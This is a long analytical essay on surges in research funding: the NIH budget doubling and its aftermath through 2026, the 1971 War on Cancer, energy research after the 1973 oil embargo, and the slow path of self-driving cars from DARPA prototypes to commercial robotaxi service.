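In 1998 a bipartisan coalition in Congress wanted to double the NIH budget over ten years, according to Freeman and Van Reenen's *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009). The Clinton administration chose to do it in five. Advocates placed poll-tested messages in newspapers across the country and recruited leading scientists to argue for the increase. According to Pacific Standard's *How We’re Unintentionally Defunding the National Institutes of Health*, a federation of biologists' societies promised that more money would encourage bolder proposals and help more young scientists start their own laboratories. The Bush administration completed the doubling in 2003 and then held the budget roughly level.

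The budgets below come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). The other columns are sums of Freeman and Van Reenen's counts of first-time and experienced applicants for R01s and similar grants. The R01, NIH's main grant, pays for one scientist's project and the team that works on it.

| Fiscal year | Budget ($ billions) | Budget in 2024 prices ($ billions) | Applications | New awards | Success rate |
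|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | 29.9 | 20,483 | 6,327 | 30.9% |
| 1999 | 15.6 | 33.1 | 22,135 | 7,111 | 32.1% |
| 2000 | 17.8 | 36.5 | 22,229 | 7,108 | 32.0% |
| 2001 | 20.5 | 40.5 | 22,039 | 6,990 | 31.7% |
| 2002 | 23.3 | 44.6 | 22,272 | 6,834 | 30.7% |
| 2003 | 27.2 | 50.2 | 24,702 | 7,450 | 30.2% |
| 2004 | 28.0 | 50.0 | 27,654 | 7,035 | 25.4% |
| 2005 | 28.6 | 49.1 | 28,540 | 6,489 | 22.7% |
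| 2006 | 28.6 | 46.8 | 29,221 | 6,061 | 20.7% |

The budget grew by at least 14% in every year of the doubling and by no more than 3.2% in any year from 2004 to 2015. After inflation, the 2015 budget bought 22% less research than the 2003 one. Larger increases had almost closed the gap by 2023, but it has since widened to 10%. The 2007 budget still bought 54% more research than the 1998 one, so Freeman and Van Reenen were too gloomy when they wrote that the first few years of decline undid much of the doubling.

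### Where the money went

NIH made fewer new R01 awards in 2006 than in 1998, although its budget was 57% larger after inflation. This was partly because the average grant had grown. NIH spending on research grants of all kinds rose from $9.8 billion in 1998 to $18.5 billion in 2003, or by a factor of about 1.88. Higher prices account for a factor of 1.18, growth in the average grant after inflation for about 1.17, and a larger number of grants for 1.37, and these multiply to give the total.

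Some of the money went to large team projects, often worth several million dollars each. In *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, Jeremy Berg, who directed one of NIH's institutes from 2003 to 2011, writes that these projects let NIH try new ways of supporting science and kept grant success rates from rising so far above their usual level that the increase might have caused political trouble.

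Universities expanded in response to the new money. According to The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012), they paid for the expansion with gifts, state funds and debt, and gave many of the new researchers "soft money" jobs, whose salaries depend on winning grants. More institutions began construction for biology and medicine in 2002 or 2003, just as the funding surge ended, than at any other time, according to slides quoted on Daily Kos, a political blog and a weak source for this.

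Graduate students and postdocs do most of the hands-on work in a biomedical laboratory. Postdocs have finished a doctorate but still work for a senior scientist. During the doubling, the number of postdocs in biology grew by 18% and the number of senior life-science faculty by 13%. Much of the growth in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also earned their doctorates abroad. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20% to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s could expect an academic research post.

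### Why grants became harder to win

NIH normally awards a grant for about four years but pays for one year at a time. Berg estimates that commitments to existing grants take up about three-quarters of the grant money before each year begins. New awards therefore depend on both the size of the budget and how fast it is growing.

Suppose that every grant lasts four years and costs $1 a year, and that a budget of $100 has long supported 25 new grants a year. The budget then grows by 15% a year for five years and stops at $201. In the first year of growth, earlier grants take up $75 of the $115 budget, which leaves enough for 40 new ones. By the fifth year there are 66 new grants. In the sixth year the budget stays at $201, but earlier grants take up $159 of it, so the number of new grants falls by more than a third, to 42. NIH's actual awards fell more gradually, by 19% in three years, partly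 because larger grants and team projects had kept the earlier rise small.

Applications kept rising during the flat years, partly because laboratories that had grown during the surge needed money to keep going. Freeman and Van Reenen explain another part with a simple model. A scientist wants one grant, worth V, and each proposal costs c to write. If each proposal has a chance p of winning, a second one raises the chance of getting at least one grant by p(1 − p), so it is worth writing when

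p(1 − p) > c/V

If the effort of writing a proposal is worth a tenth as much as a grant, a scientist gains by writing a second proposal whenever each one's chance of success is between about 11% and 89%. A top scientist with a 95% chance writes one proposal, but writes two if cuts lower that chance to 70%. The average successful applicant for a new grant submitted 1.7 times in 2003 and 2.1 times in 2007. Scientists therefore spent more time writing proposals and had less time to review one another's, just as money became scarcer.

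The doubling did little for young scientists. The average age at a first R01 grant was 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. More young basic scientists came to lead laboratories during the surge, but the number of young R01 holders rose only eight years later. Freeman and Van Reenen don't blame the doubling for the aging of grantees, which had begun long before. Michael Levitt, a Stanford biologist who studied grantees' ages from 1982 to 2014, told The Scientist in *Age-Related Bias in NIH Awards* that the sudden budget increase was one cause, along with the general aging of scientists. The median age has since leveled off, at 42 or 43 in every year from 2021 to 2025, according to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026).

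### Pay and the supply of scientists

Training a biomedical scientist takes a doctorate and usually several years as a postdoc. If sponsors suddenly want more scientists than exist, they bid up the pay of those already working. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee uses survey data on wages to conclude that a significant fraction of new government research money goes into higher pay, because most research spending is salaries and the number of researchers responds little to pay. The usual estimates of what research spending achieves may therefore be 30% to 50% too high. If such an estimate put the increase in research at 10%, the true increase would be about 7%.

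The raises went mainly to fields that defense money reached, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get them, as Postrel points out in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. This pattern makes it more likely that the money caused the raises. Goolsbee argues that public research crowds out some private research, because higher pay also raises costs for companies that get no government money.

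A rough calculation shows how this lowers the effort exponent λ. Suppose a sponsor doubles spending on scientists' pay, and each 1% rise in pay attracts e% more scientists. The number of scientists then rises by a factor of 2^(e/(1+e)), and the rest of the increase goes into higher pay for each scientist.

| e | Number of scientists | Pay | λ for money, if λ for people is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
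| 0 | the same | 2 times | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 times | 1.59 times | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.68 times | 1.19 times | 0.56 |

The value of e is low in the first years of a surge and rises as students respond to better pay, so a sponsor in a hurry gets the least for its money. Immigration also raises e. Freeman and Van Reenen note that salaries rose greatly when federal research spending surged after Sputnik, a time when most American scientists came from within the country. By 1998 laboratories could recruit from around the world, and foreign postdocs arrived in large numbers, which fits the idea that immigration raises e.

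Price data also suggest that only a small part of the NIH money went to higher pay. Over the five years, the budget grew by 76% after adjusting for consumer prices and by 66% after adjusting for biomedical research prices, which include pay, so research prices rose only about 6% more than consumer prices. This comparison may understate the problem, because the research price index doesn't measure whether the newest recruits were less productive than the people already in the field.

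### The cost of growing fast

Even if enough people are available, a sudden expansion disrupts laboratories and leaves too many trainees when it stops. Freeman and Van Reenen adapt a standard model of investment in machinery. The number of researchers this year is

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

Here I is the number of new recruits and δ is the share of researchers who leave each year. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and 5% leave each year, so it needs five recruits a year to stay the same size. The table shows what happens if the field doubles in equal yearly steps and then stops growing. It also compares the total disruption, on the usual assumption that disruption grows with the square of each year's expansion.

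| Time taken to double | Recruits in the last year of growth | Recruits a year afterward | Adjustment cost, against the five-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 29 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 years | 19.5 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 years | 14.8 | 10 | 25% |

After a five-year doubling, two-thirds of the openings for recruits disappear, even though the field is at its largest. On these assumptions, the ten-year plan that Congress first favored would have halved the cost of adjustment. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend choosing a sustainable level of research and approaching it gradually. They also suggest that universities set aside part of each grant to support researchers when budgets level off.

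They concede that a sudden jump in spending would be best if most of the cost were fixed, for example if opening five laboratories took no more effort than opening one. Their model also leaves out most of the benefit of having results earlier, which is the purpose of a crash program. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter version of their argument in Issues in Science and Technology, they accept that sharp increases are sometimes better than steady growth.

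Steady growth would also have given NIH less total money for many years. The Finch and Pea's *All trace of the doubled NIH budget has vanished* (2013) compares the actual budget with one that grew from its 1998 level by 3.3% a year in real terms, the average from 1971 to 1998. The steadily growing budget would have overtaken the actual one in 2011, but its total since 1998 would not have caught up until 2019, even if the actual total leaves out the roughly $10 billion in emergency money NIH received in 2009. The doubling gave scientists more money sooner, but it led to the disruption afterward. It's also far from certain that Congress would have kept up 3.3% growth for twenty years.

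### Papers, patents and drugs

Freeman and Van Reenen report that most scientists think the doubling sped up discovery a good deal, but Freeman and Van Reenen themselves found little clear evidence of it. They cite a count by Frederick Sachs, who found that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew steadily before and after 1999, with no sharp acceleration. Biology and medicine's share of American scientific papers didn't rise between 1995 and 2005, although those fields received a growing share of the money for basic research. Real spending was growing by about 11% a year, so papers per dollar almost certainly fell. With an effort exponent of 0.5, the surge should have sped up research by about 30%, which would probably have shown up in the counts, though perhaps with a delay of several years. The counts also don't measure how important each paper was.

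Another study cited there, by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, compared scientists who narrowly won NIH grants between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed them. The winners published only slightly more, though the gap was larger among younger scientists. The comparison isolates the effect of a grant well, because little but luck separates the two groups. But some of the scientists who missed out may have found other funding, which would make the grants look less useful than they were.

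The evidence on patents is more favorable. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) used quirks in NIH's rules for judging proposals, which give some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to a net increase of 2.3 patents held by private firms, and grants for basic research led to patents about as often as grants for applied research. At that rate, the extra $13.5 billion in the 2003 budget would have produced about 3,100 patents. But the rate is probably lower when every area grows at once, because an area can't then expand by drawing scientists from its neighbors.

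Defenders of public research also argue that it attracts private money. *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, cites an estimate that each extra dollar of public research leads to another 27 cents of private research spending. This estimate and Goolsbee's findings could both be right, though they seem to conflict. If public money raises scientists' pay, companies might spend more on research without employing more researchers.

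Drugs are the hardest output to judge because they take so long to develop. If they take the 10 to 15 years that vaccines normally do, drugs approved during the doubling came from research that NIH had funded earlier, and research from 2003 would have led to new drugs between about 2013 and 2018. Dividing the drugs approved in a year by that year's budget would therefore make any surge look wasteful at first. It is reasonable to argue that the benefits came later, but difficult to test. For example, the work on viral proteins that allowed researchers to design Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in two days dates mostly from the 2010s, and it is hard to say how much of it depended on people or laboratories that the doubling had paid for.

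### The disruptions of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 NIH began paying the full cost of many more grants at the start instead of one year at a time. A four-year grant paid this way uses money that could have started three others. NIH's budget was almost unchanged, but it made 20.5% fewer new research project awards, while applications rose by 12.9%. The success rate fell from 18.5% to 13.0%, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). The number of scientists winning their first R01 or similar grant fell from 2,254 to 1,735.

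The government had also terminated 1,392 NIH grants by April 2026, with $539 million unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). In the previous 13 years, NIH had ended fewer than six grants midway. Many of the terminated or paused grants have since resumed. The administration asked Congress to cut NIH's 2026 budget by 40.6%. Congress instead raised it by 1% and barred NIH from spending more on up-front funding than in 2025. By March 20, however, NIH had committed only $5.8 billion to outside research, well below the amount by that date in any of the previous five years, according to AAMC, which represents American medical schools.

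These figures count grants, and any loss of discoveries will take years to show up in papers and patents. Using his model, Berg estimates that repeating the 2025 level of up-front funding would mean about 970 fewer new grants in 2026, roughly a tenth of the total, and that NIH would have needed a budget increase of about 6.7% to avoid that drop.

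## Spending before the needed knowledge exists: the War on Cancer and energy research after 1973

The goal of the NIH doubling was a bigger budget rather than any particular discovery. A generation earlier, Congress had given one part of NIH, the National Cancer Institute (NCI), a far more specific task. Backers of that effort wanted to defeat cancer the way NASA had reached the moon.

Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research for decades, led the campaign. On December 9, 1969, less than five months after the first moon landing, her committee ran a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer" (KFF Health News, *The War on Cancer at 50*). It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of cancer treatment, to persuade readers that a cure was within reach. A year later, a panel of advisers to the Senate reported that recent advances had opened more promising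 lines of research than ever before and that funding for them was grossly inadequate (Rettig 1977, *Cancer Crusade*). In January 1971, President Nixon asked for an extra $100 million and the same "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" (quoted in Ami Magazine).

Most biomedical scientists opposed the original plan, which would have taken NCI out of NIH. James Shannon, NIH's longtime director, wanted any new money to go to basic research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*. Congress compromised by leaving NCI inside NIH but letting NCI's director send a budget straight to the president. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on December 23, 1971.

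The act promised $1.6 billion over three years, according to Conquer Magazine's *The War on Cancer*, and someone suggested that a cure would arrive by the 1976 bicentennial. Vincent DeVita, who ran NCI in the 1980s, later called that hope too optimistic and said "everyone knew that". His remark appears in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a set of statements by Nixon and people who had overseen the program.

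The increase in cancer funding was smaller than comparisons with Apollo implied. The promised funding of about $530 million a year was a little over twice NCI's 1971 budget of $227 million and equal to about 0.04% of GDP, a tenth of Apollo's peak share. By 1991 NCI was spending nearly $2 billion a year, between two and three times its 1971 budget after inflation.

### What the money could not speed up

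Arthur Upton, NCI's director from 1977 to 1979, often had to explain why the War on Cancer lagged behind the Manhattan Project and Apollo. He answered that those two were essentially engineering efforts, because the science had advanced far enough for managers to plan and schedule the work in detail. In 1971, when the War on Cancer began, nobody had identified a gene whose damage starts a human cancer.

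Cancer is also many diseases. The 15 cancer sites that killed the most Americans in 1971 accounted for 81% of cancer deaths, according to the American Cancer Society's *A Half Century of Progress in ‘War on Cancer’* (2021). Each extra route improved the Manhattan Project's chances because only one had to work, but a campaign to cure cancer has to succeed against nearly every type. If researchers had a 90% chance of curing each of the 15, independently of the others, they would have only a 21% chance of curing them all.

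Major progress against one cancer can leave the total number of cancer deaths almost unchanged. Death rates for every major childhood cancer fell by about half between the 1970s and the mid-1990s, but children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 American cancer deaths in 1993, according to *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997).

Trials also take years, partly because doctors often treat five years of survival as a cure. A trial that recruits patients for three years and follows each for five takes eight years, so a drug that was ready on the day Nixon signed the act would have had its results at the end of 1979. A richer sponsor can recruit patients faster but can't shorten the five years of follow-up. New treatments also had to reach ordinary hospitals, and DeVita says NCI took a decade to build the network that spread them.

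The extra money may have sped up progress even though the deadline was missed. Suppose curing most cancers would have taken 60 years at the 1971 budget. With three times the budget and an effort exponent λ of 0.5, it would have taken about 35 years, which is 25 years sooner but still three decades after the bicentennial.

### The search for cancer viruses

One part of the program did resemble a crash program. In the mid-1960s NCI had started looking for viruses that cause cancer in people, since viruses were known to cause tumors in animals and a vaccine against such a virus might prevent the disease. The act allowed NCI to expand this search, according to Frank Rauscher, NCI's director from 1972 to 1976. Viruses turned out to cause only a minority of human cancers, though these include nearly all cervical cancers.

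The study of animal tumor viruses led instead to the discovery that normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer if something alters them or makes them too active. Biologists call the altered versions oncogenes. The Rous sarcoma virus needs only one of its genes, src, to cause tumors in chickens. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and two colleagues reported that healthy birds carry almost the same gene in their own DNA. The virus had picked it up from a chicken cell. In 1982 several groups found that an oncogene in a human bladder cancer differed from the healthy gene by a single letter of DNA.

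Treatments took longer. Researchers first found the gene abl in a virus that causes leukemia in mice, and later learned that a rearranged human version drives one form of human leukemia. Imatinib, a pill that blocks the resulting protein, reached American patients in 2001, thirty years after the National Cancer Act.

Rauscher thought the discovery of oncogenes might be one of the virus program's most important legacies. Nobody knows how much later the discovery would have come without the extra money, and scientists had known about the Rous virus since 1911. But NCI did pay for a lot of basic biology. DeVita wrote that in the 1980s NCI had about a quarter of NIH's budget and supported half of US molecular biology research. Jonathan Rhoads, a surgeon who also contributed to the 1991 collection, recalled fears that the money would disappear into endless hit-or-miss drug trials. Instead, most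 of it went to research on how cancers start and spread, so NCI spent much of the surge as Shannon had wanted.

### The death rate since 1971

The number of deaths is a poor measure of progress, because cancer mostly kills older people and the United States now has many more of them. About 505,000 Americans died of cancer in 1990, and the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) projects more than 626,000 deaths in 2026. Statisticians therefore use an age-adjusted death rate, which averages the death rates of all age groups using the age mix of one fixed population, here that of 2000.

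| Year | Cancer deaths per 100,000 people, age-adjusted | Change since 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | about 200 | – |
| 1991 | 215.3 | +7% |
| 2000 | 199.6 | about the same |
| 2005 | 183.8 | −8% |
| 2019 | about 146 | −27% |
| 2023 | about 142 | −29% |

The 1991 peak comes from the National Cancer Institute, and the rates for 2000 and 2005 come from a government table, *Death Rates from Malignant Neoplasms, by Selected Characteristics*. The other three are calculated from percentage changes that the American Cancer Society reports.

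In the mid-1980s the National Cancer Institute adopted a new goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000. The rate was 210 per 100,000 people in 1984, according to *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem* in Issues in Science and Technology, and by 2000 it had fallen by 5%. Over the ten years to 2023 it fell by about 1.5% a year. At that pace it would reach half of its 1991 peak in about 2041.

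In 1986 John Bailar wrote that some 35 years of work on cancer treatment had to count as a "qualified failure". In 1997 he and Heather Gornik gave the best-known negative verdict on the War on Cancer, finding that the cancer death rate in 1994 was 6% higher than in 1970. Rates had fallen by about a quarter among people under 55 but risen by 15% to 20% among older people, who account for most of the deaths. They called the effect of new treatments on mortality "largely disappointing" and wanted to move much of the money from treatment to prevention. They also correctly expected the rate to keep falling because Americans were smoking less.

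Critics of the 1986 paper replied that doctors were not yet using the latest research and that more findings were on the way. Later data partly support them. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) reports that by 2006 the cancer death rate was 21% below its 1990 peak for men and 12% below its 1991 peak for women. Compared with 1970, however, the rates had fallen only 11% and 6%.

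Survival figures look much better, with five-year survival rising from 49% in the mid-1970s to 70% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. But earlier diagnosis raises this figure even if it saves nobody. Someone who will die of a tumor at 70 survives three years if doctors find it at 67 and six years if they find it at 64. Gains among patients whose cancer has spread are harder to explain this way. Since the mid-1990s, five-year survival has risen from 16% to 35% for metastatic melanoma and from 2% to 10% for metastatic lung cancer, according to *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026). Better scans may account for some of that, since they reveal smaller metastases sooner. Still, Bailar and Gornik's doubts about treatment now look too strong.

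### Smoking, screening and treatment

Most of the improvement came from people not getting cancer. *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (Goddard, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to estimate that about 5.9 million deaths were averted from cancers of the lung, breast, colon and rectum, prostate and cervix. Lung cancer accounts for about 3.45 million of them, according to Science News' *Cancer screening and quitting smoking have saved nearly 6 million lives*, and 98% of those are due to less smoking. The decline in smoking therefore averted about 3.4 million deaths, or 57% of the total. Prevention and screening together averted 4.75 million, so screening, including the removal of precancerous growths, averted about 1.4 million (23%) and better treatment about 1.2 million (20%).

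These shares somewhat understate the contribution of treatment, because the model leaves out leukemia, lymphoma and the childhood cancers, where drugs made a great difference. The shares also vary by cancer type. Screening and treatment both mattered in breast and colorectal cancer, while screening accounts for 56% of the averted prostate cancer deaths.

The War on Cancer deserves only part of the credit for the decline in smoking. According to Siegel and colleagues, 42% of American adults smoked in 1964, the year the Surgeon General warned that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and 11% did in 2023. The American Cancer Society credits public awareness, cigarette taxes and smoke-free laws. NCI's research strengthened the case against tobacco, but the Surgeon General had reported the main finding seven years before Nixon signed the National Cancer Act.

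The often-quoted figure of 4.8 million deaths averted since 1991 needs similar care. Siegel and colleagues calculate it by comparing actual deaths with the number expected if death rates had stayed at their peak. Smoking helped create that peak, so part of the total comes from the end of a smoking epidemic.

Politicians have since returned to the comparison with Apollo. Joe Biden launched a Cancer Moonshot as vice president in 2016, and as president in 2022 he set a goal of cutting the cancer death rate by at least half in 25 years. That requires a decline of 2.7% a year, almost twice the recent pace. In *Mission Possible?*, Memorial Sloan Kettering's look back at the 1971 act, Craig Thompson, who then ran the cancer center, said basic scientists would resist the name because cancer researchers still lack some of the basic science. *Shooting for the Moon* (Banik, Ruan and colleagues), a Canadian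 study of a similar goal, halving cancer mortality by 2050, supports his point. It estimates that existing measures could prevent only around 30% of cancer deaths by then, so the rest of the reduction would have to come from new discoveries.

### Energy research after the oil embargo

In 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States, and fuel prices rose sharply. Four years later President Carter called the response to the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". According to the Congressional Research Service, the government spent $118 billion in 2008 dollars on energy technology from 1974 to 2008, compared with $98 billion on Apollo. The energy program was slow, since the spending was spread over 35 years and peaked at 0.1% of GDP. But from 1975 to 1980 it averaged $7 billion a year, as much as Apollo did, so a shortage of money wasn't the problem for at least those six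 years.

Conflicting goals hampered energy research after 1973. The government wanted more kinds of energy, technologies that companies could sell at a profit, and less pollution. Fuel made from coal would reduce dependence on foreign oil, but it was expensive and dirty. The money was also split among several fields. Between 1978 and 2018, nuclear power received 37% of it, fossil fuels 24%, renewables 18%, energy efficiency 16% and electric systems 6%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018).

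NASA was its own customer, but energy technologies had to compete with oil for private buyers. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support plants that companies considered too risky. Oil prices then fell, the Reagan administration had little interest, and the corporation, which also had environmental and administrative problems, closed in 1986. If, for example, engineers had an 80% chance of making such a plant work and there were a 30% chance that oil would stay expensive enough for people to buy the plant's fuel, the chance of success would be 24%. Unlimited money for engineering could raise it only to 30%.

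The surge in energy research spending ended along with high energy prices. Annual spending, in 2016 dollars, fell from $8.6 billion in 1979 to about $2 billion in the late 1990s. The research may have been better than its reputation, since the Congressional Research Service compares budgets and goals but doesn't measure results.

### Unclear goals or missing knowledge

Upton and Thompson both hold that a surge works only if the problem is well defined and the science is already known. A few cases help to separate these two conditions.

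| Program | Goal | Knowledge missing at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | One landing, with a deadline | Little | Landed in eight years |
| COVID-19 vaccines | A vaccine at least 50% effective | Little | Eleven months |
| HIV vaccine | An effective vaccine | How to produce the right antibodies | None after decades |
| Halving cancer deaths | One number, by 2000 | How most cancers arise and how to stop them | A 5% decline |
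| Synthetic fuels | Security, profit and clean air at once | Little | Closed after six years |

The goal for 2000 was very clear, since a single statistic would show whether NCI had met it, and NCI missed it by a wide margin. The HIV vaccine is a similar case. Missing knowledge therefore explains more of the disappointment over cancer than the choice of goal does. For synthetic fuels, conflicting goals and the price of oil explain more, because engineers had already made liquid fuel from coal during the Second World War. Judging from these few cases, either missing knowledge or conflicting goals can defeat a surge, and a clear goal doesn't make up for missing science.

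"Known science" is too strict a condition. The Manhattan Project also began with large gaps in its knowledge, but its physicists could list what they had to find out and pursue rival plants and designs to cover the possible answers. Upton wrote that with cancer, nobody could predict even the nature and extent of the research still needed.

This distinction is easier to draw in hindsight. The Senate's cancer advisers believed in 1970 that the science was ready, as George Low's group at NASA had in 1961. But Low's group could say what NASA had to build, in what order and at roughly what cost, while the cancer advisers could only point to promising areas of research, a much weaker basis for setting a date.

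## From a working demonstration to a finished product: self-driving cars since 2004

Working prototypes of self-driving cars existed by 2005, but companies still missed their launch dates by years, even though a prototype looks like a better basis for setting a date than a list of promising research areas.

DARPA had paid for an autonomous vehicle as early as the 1980s. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could finish a course of about 150 miles in the Mojave Desert. Nobody won, and the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 7.3 miles. Nineteen months later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a closed air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Six teams finished, and Carnegie Mellon won with a car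 it had developed with General Motors.

Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and started its own project in 2009. In less than two years, by the autumn of 2010, its cars had driven ten difficult 100-mile routes without a human taking over. Turning that demonstration into a product took another ten years. The project, by then a company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

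### Money and promised dates

Estimates of the industry's spending differ widely. The Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion in investments between August 2014 and June 2017, but this included the purchase prices of companies, which went to their former owners rather than to engineers. The Information, a technology news site, estimated that 30 companies had spent about $16 billion on development by the end of 2019. In October 2022 Bloomberg put the total at about $100 billion. Waymo alone raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

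Much of the early money followed promises like these.

| Company | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2012: ordinary people would have self-driving cars within five years | First public rides with nobody at the wheel in 2020, in one area |
| Ford | 2016: a car without a steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing fleets by 2021 | No such car; Argo AI, which Ford had funded to develop the software, closed in October 2022 |
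| Lyft | 2016: most of its rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | Sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| Tesla | 2016: a car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such trip by then |
| GM's Cruise | 2017: a large driverless taxi service in 2019 | Paid rides in San Francisco from June 2022; GM stopped funding it in December 2024 |
| Waymo | 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | At least 3,800 cars in September 2026 and perhaps 90,000 trips a day |
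| Tesla | 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | First service in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |
| Tesla | 2025: service for half of the US population by the end of the year | Service in two metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 |

Ford wrote off $2.7 billion when Argo closed, and GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Promising early dates helped companies sell cars and raise money, so some of the dates may have been earlier than the engineers privately expected.

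### Driverless service in late 2026

Two companies now run most of the driverless taxis in the United States.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Places served | 15 cities (October) | Eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus the San Francisco Bay Area with a person at the wheel (November) |
| Cars | At least 3,800 in service (September) | 1,507 registered in Texas (November) |
| Miles with nobody at the wheel | 271.3 million by the end of June | Nearly 2 million by the end of September |

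Waymo's fleet figure comes from a Bloomberg breakdown reproduced in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). The list of Tesla's cities is from the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), and Tesla's mileage is from UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. The number of registered cars is a poor guide to the number in service. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1,321 cars on the Texas register in November, but Herger's table shows only about 500 operating there in September.

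Waymo's paid rides grew from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*) and 500,000 in March 2026 (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). The best recent figures come from California's regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 rides in the state in September. If Waymo's cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, the whole fleet would have given about 650,000 rides a week. Herger's guess of 4 million a month looks too high, because it includes 1.4 million for the Bay Area alone, more than the monthly average for all of California in July and August.

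Waymo's service still loses money. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on $372 million of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles that quarter without a passenger.

Waymo calculates that by the end of June 2026 its cars had been in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. It also calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The company takes its crashes from mandatory federal reports, and peer-reviewed journals have published its method. The comparison leaves out freeways. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

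### Why the last part took longest

A car that can finish a 132-mile race is still far from a safe product. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.8 million miles, roughly 36,000 times the length of that race. Most of the remaining work is in situations that a test car almost never encounters.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of odd situation, and each turns up once in ten million miles. According to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. That fleet would have had only a 12% chance of meeting any one kind. But together the 100 kinds would turn up once every 100,000 miles. If the car injured someone each time, it would injure people 13 times as often as human drivers do. Engineers would have to prepare for all 100 kinds, most of which they had never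 seen.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, which is sensible after most collisions, but it had not detected that she was underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet, making her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's permits that month.

Brooks estimated that repairing a software error has a 20% to 50% chance of introducing another. If each fix creates q new faults on average, removing 1,000 faults takes 1,000/(1 − q) fixes, which is 1,250 if q is 0.2 and 2,000 if q is 0.5. Some new faults appear only after many more miles of driving with the repaired software, so some repairs have to wait for earlier ones to be tested.

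Waymo got its service running without solving every rare case. It limits where the cars go, and a car can send a request for help to a person in a remote center when its software is uncertain. Cars in California sent 161,824 of these requests in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. Even so, Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026. Liberal.gr reports that two federal agencies were investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

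### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

A company also has to know that its car is safe, and deaths are too rare for ordinary testing to settle this quickly. Kalra and Paddock worked out how many miles a fleet would need. If a car has a chance F of a failure in each mile, the number of failure-free miles needed to show this with confidence C is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. Cars exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

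Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or 200 million a year. The table applies both rates.

| What the miles must show | Miles needed | 100 cars, day and night | At Waymo's 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than human drivers', after no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.4 years |
| The same, after one death | 435 million | 20 years | 2.2 years |
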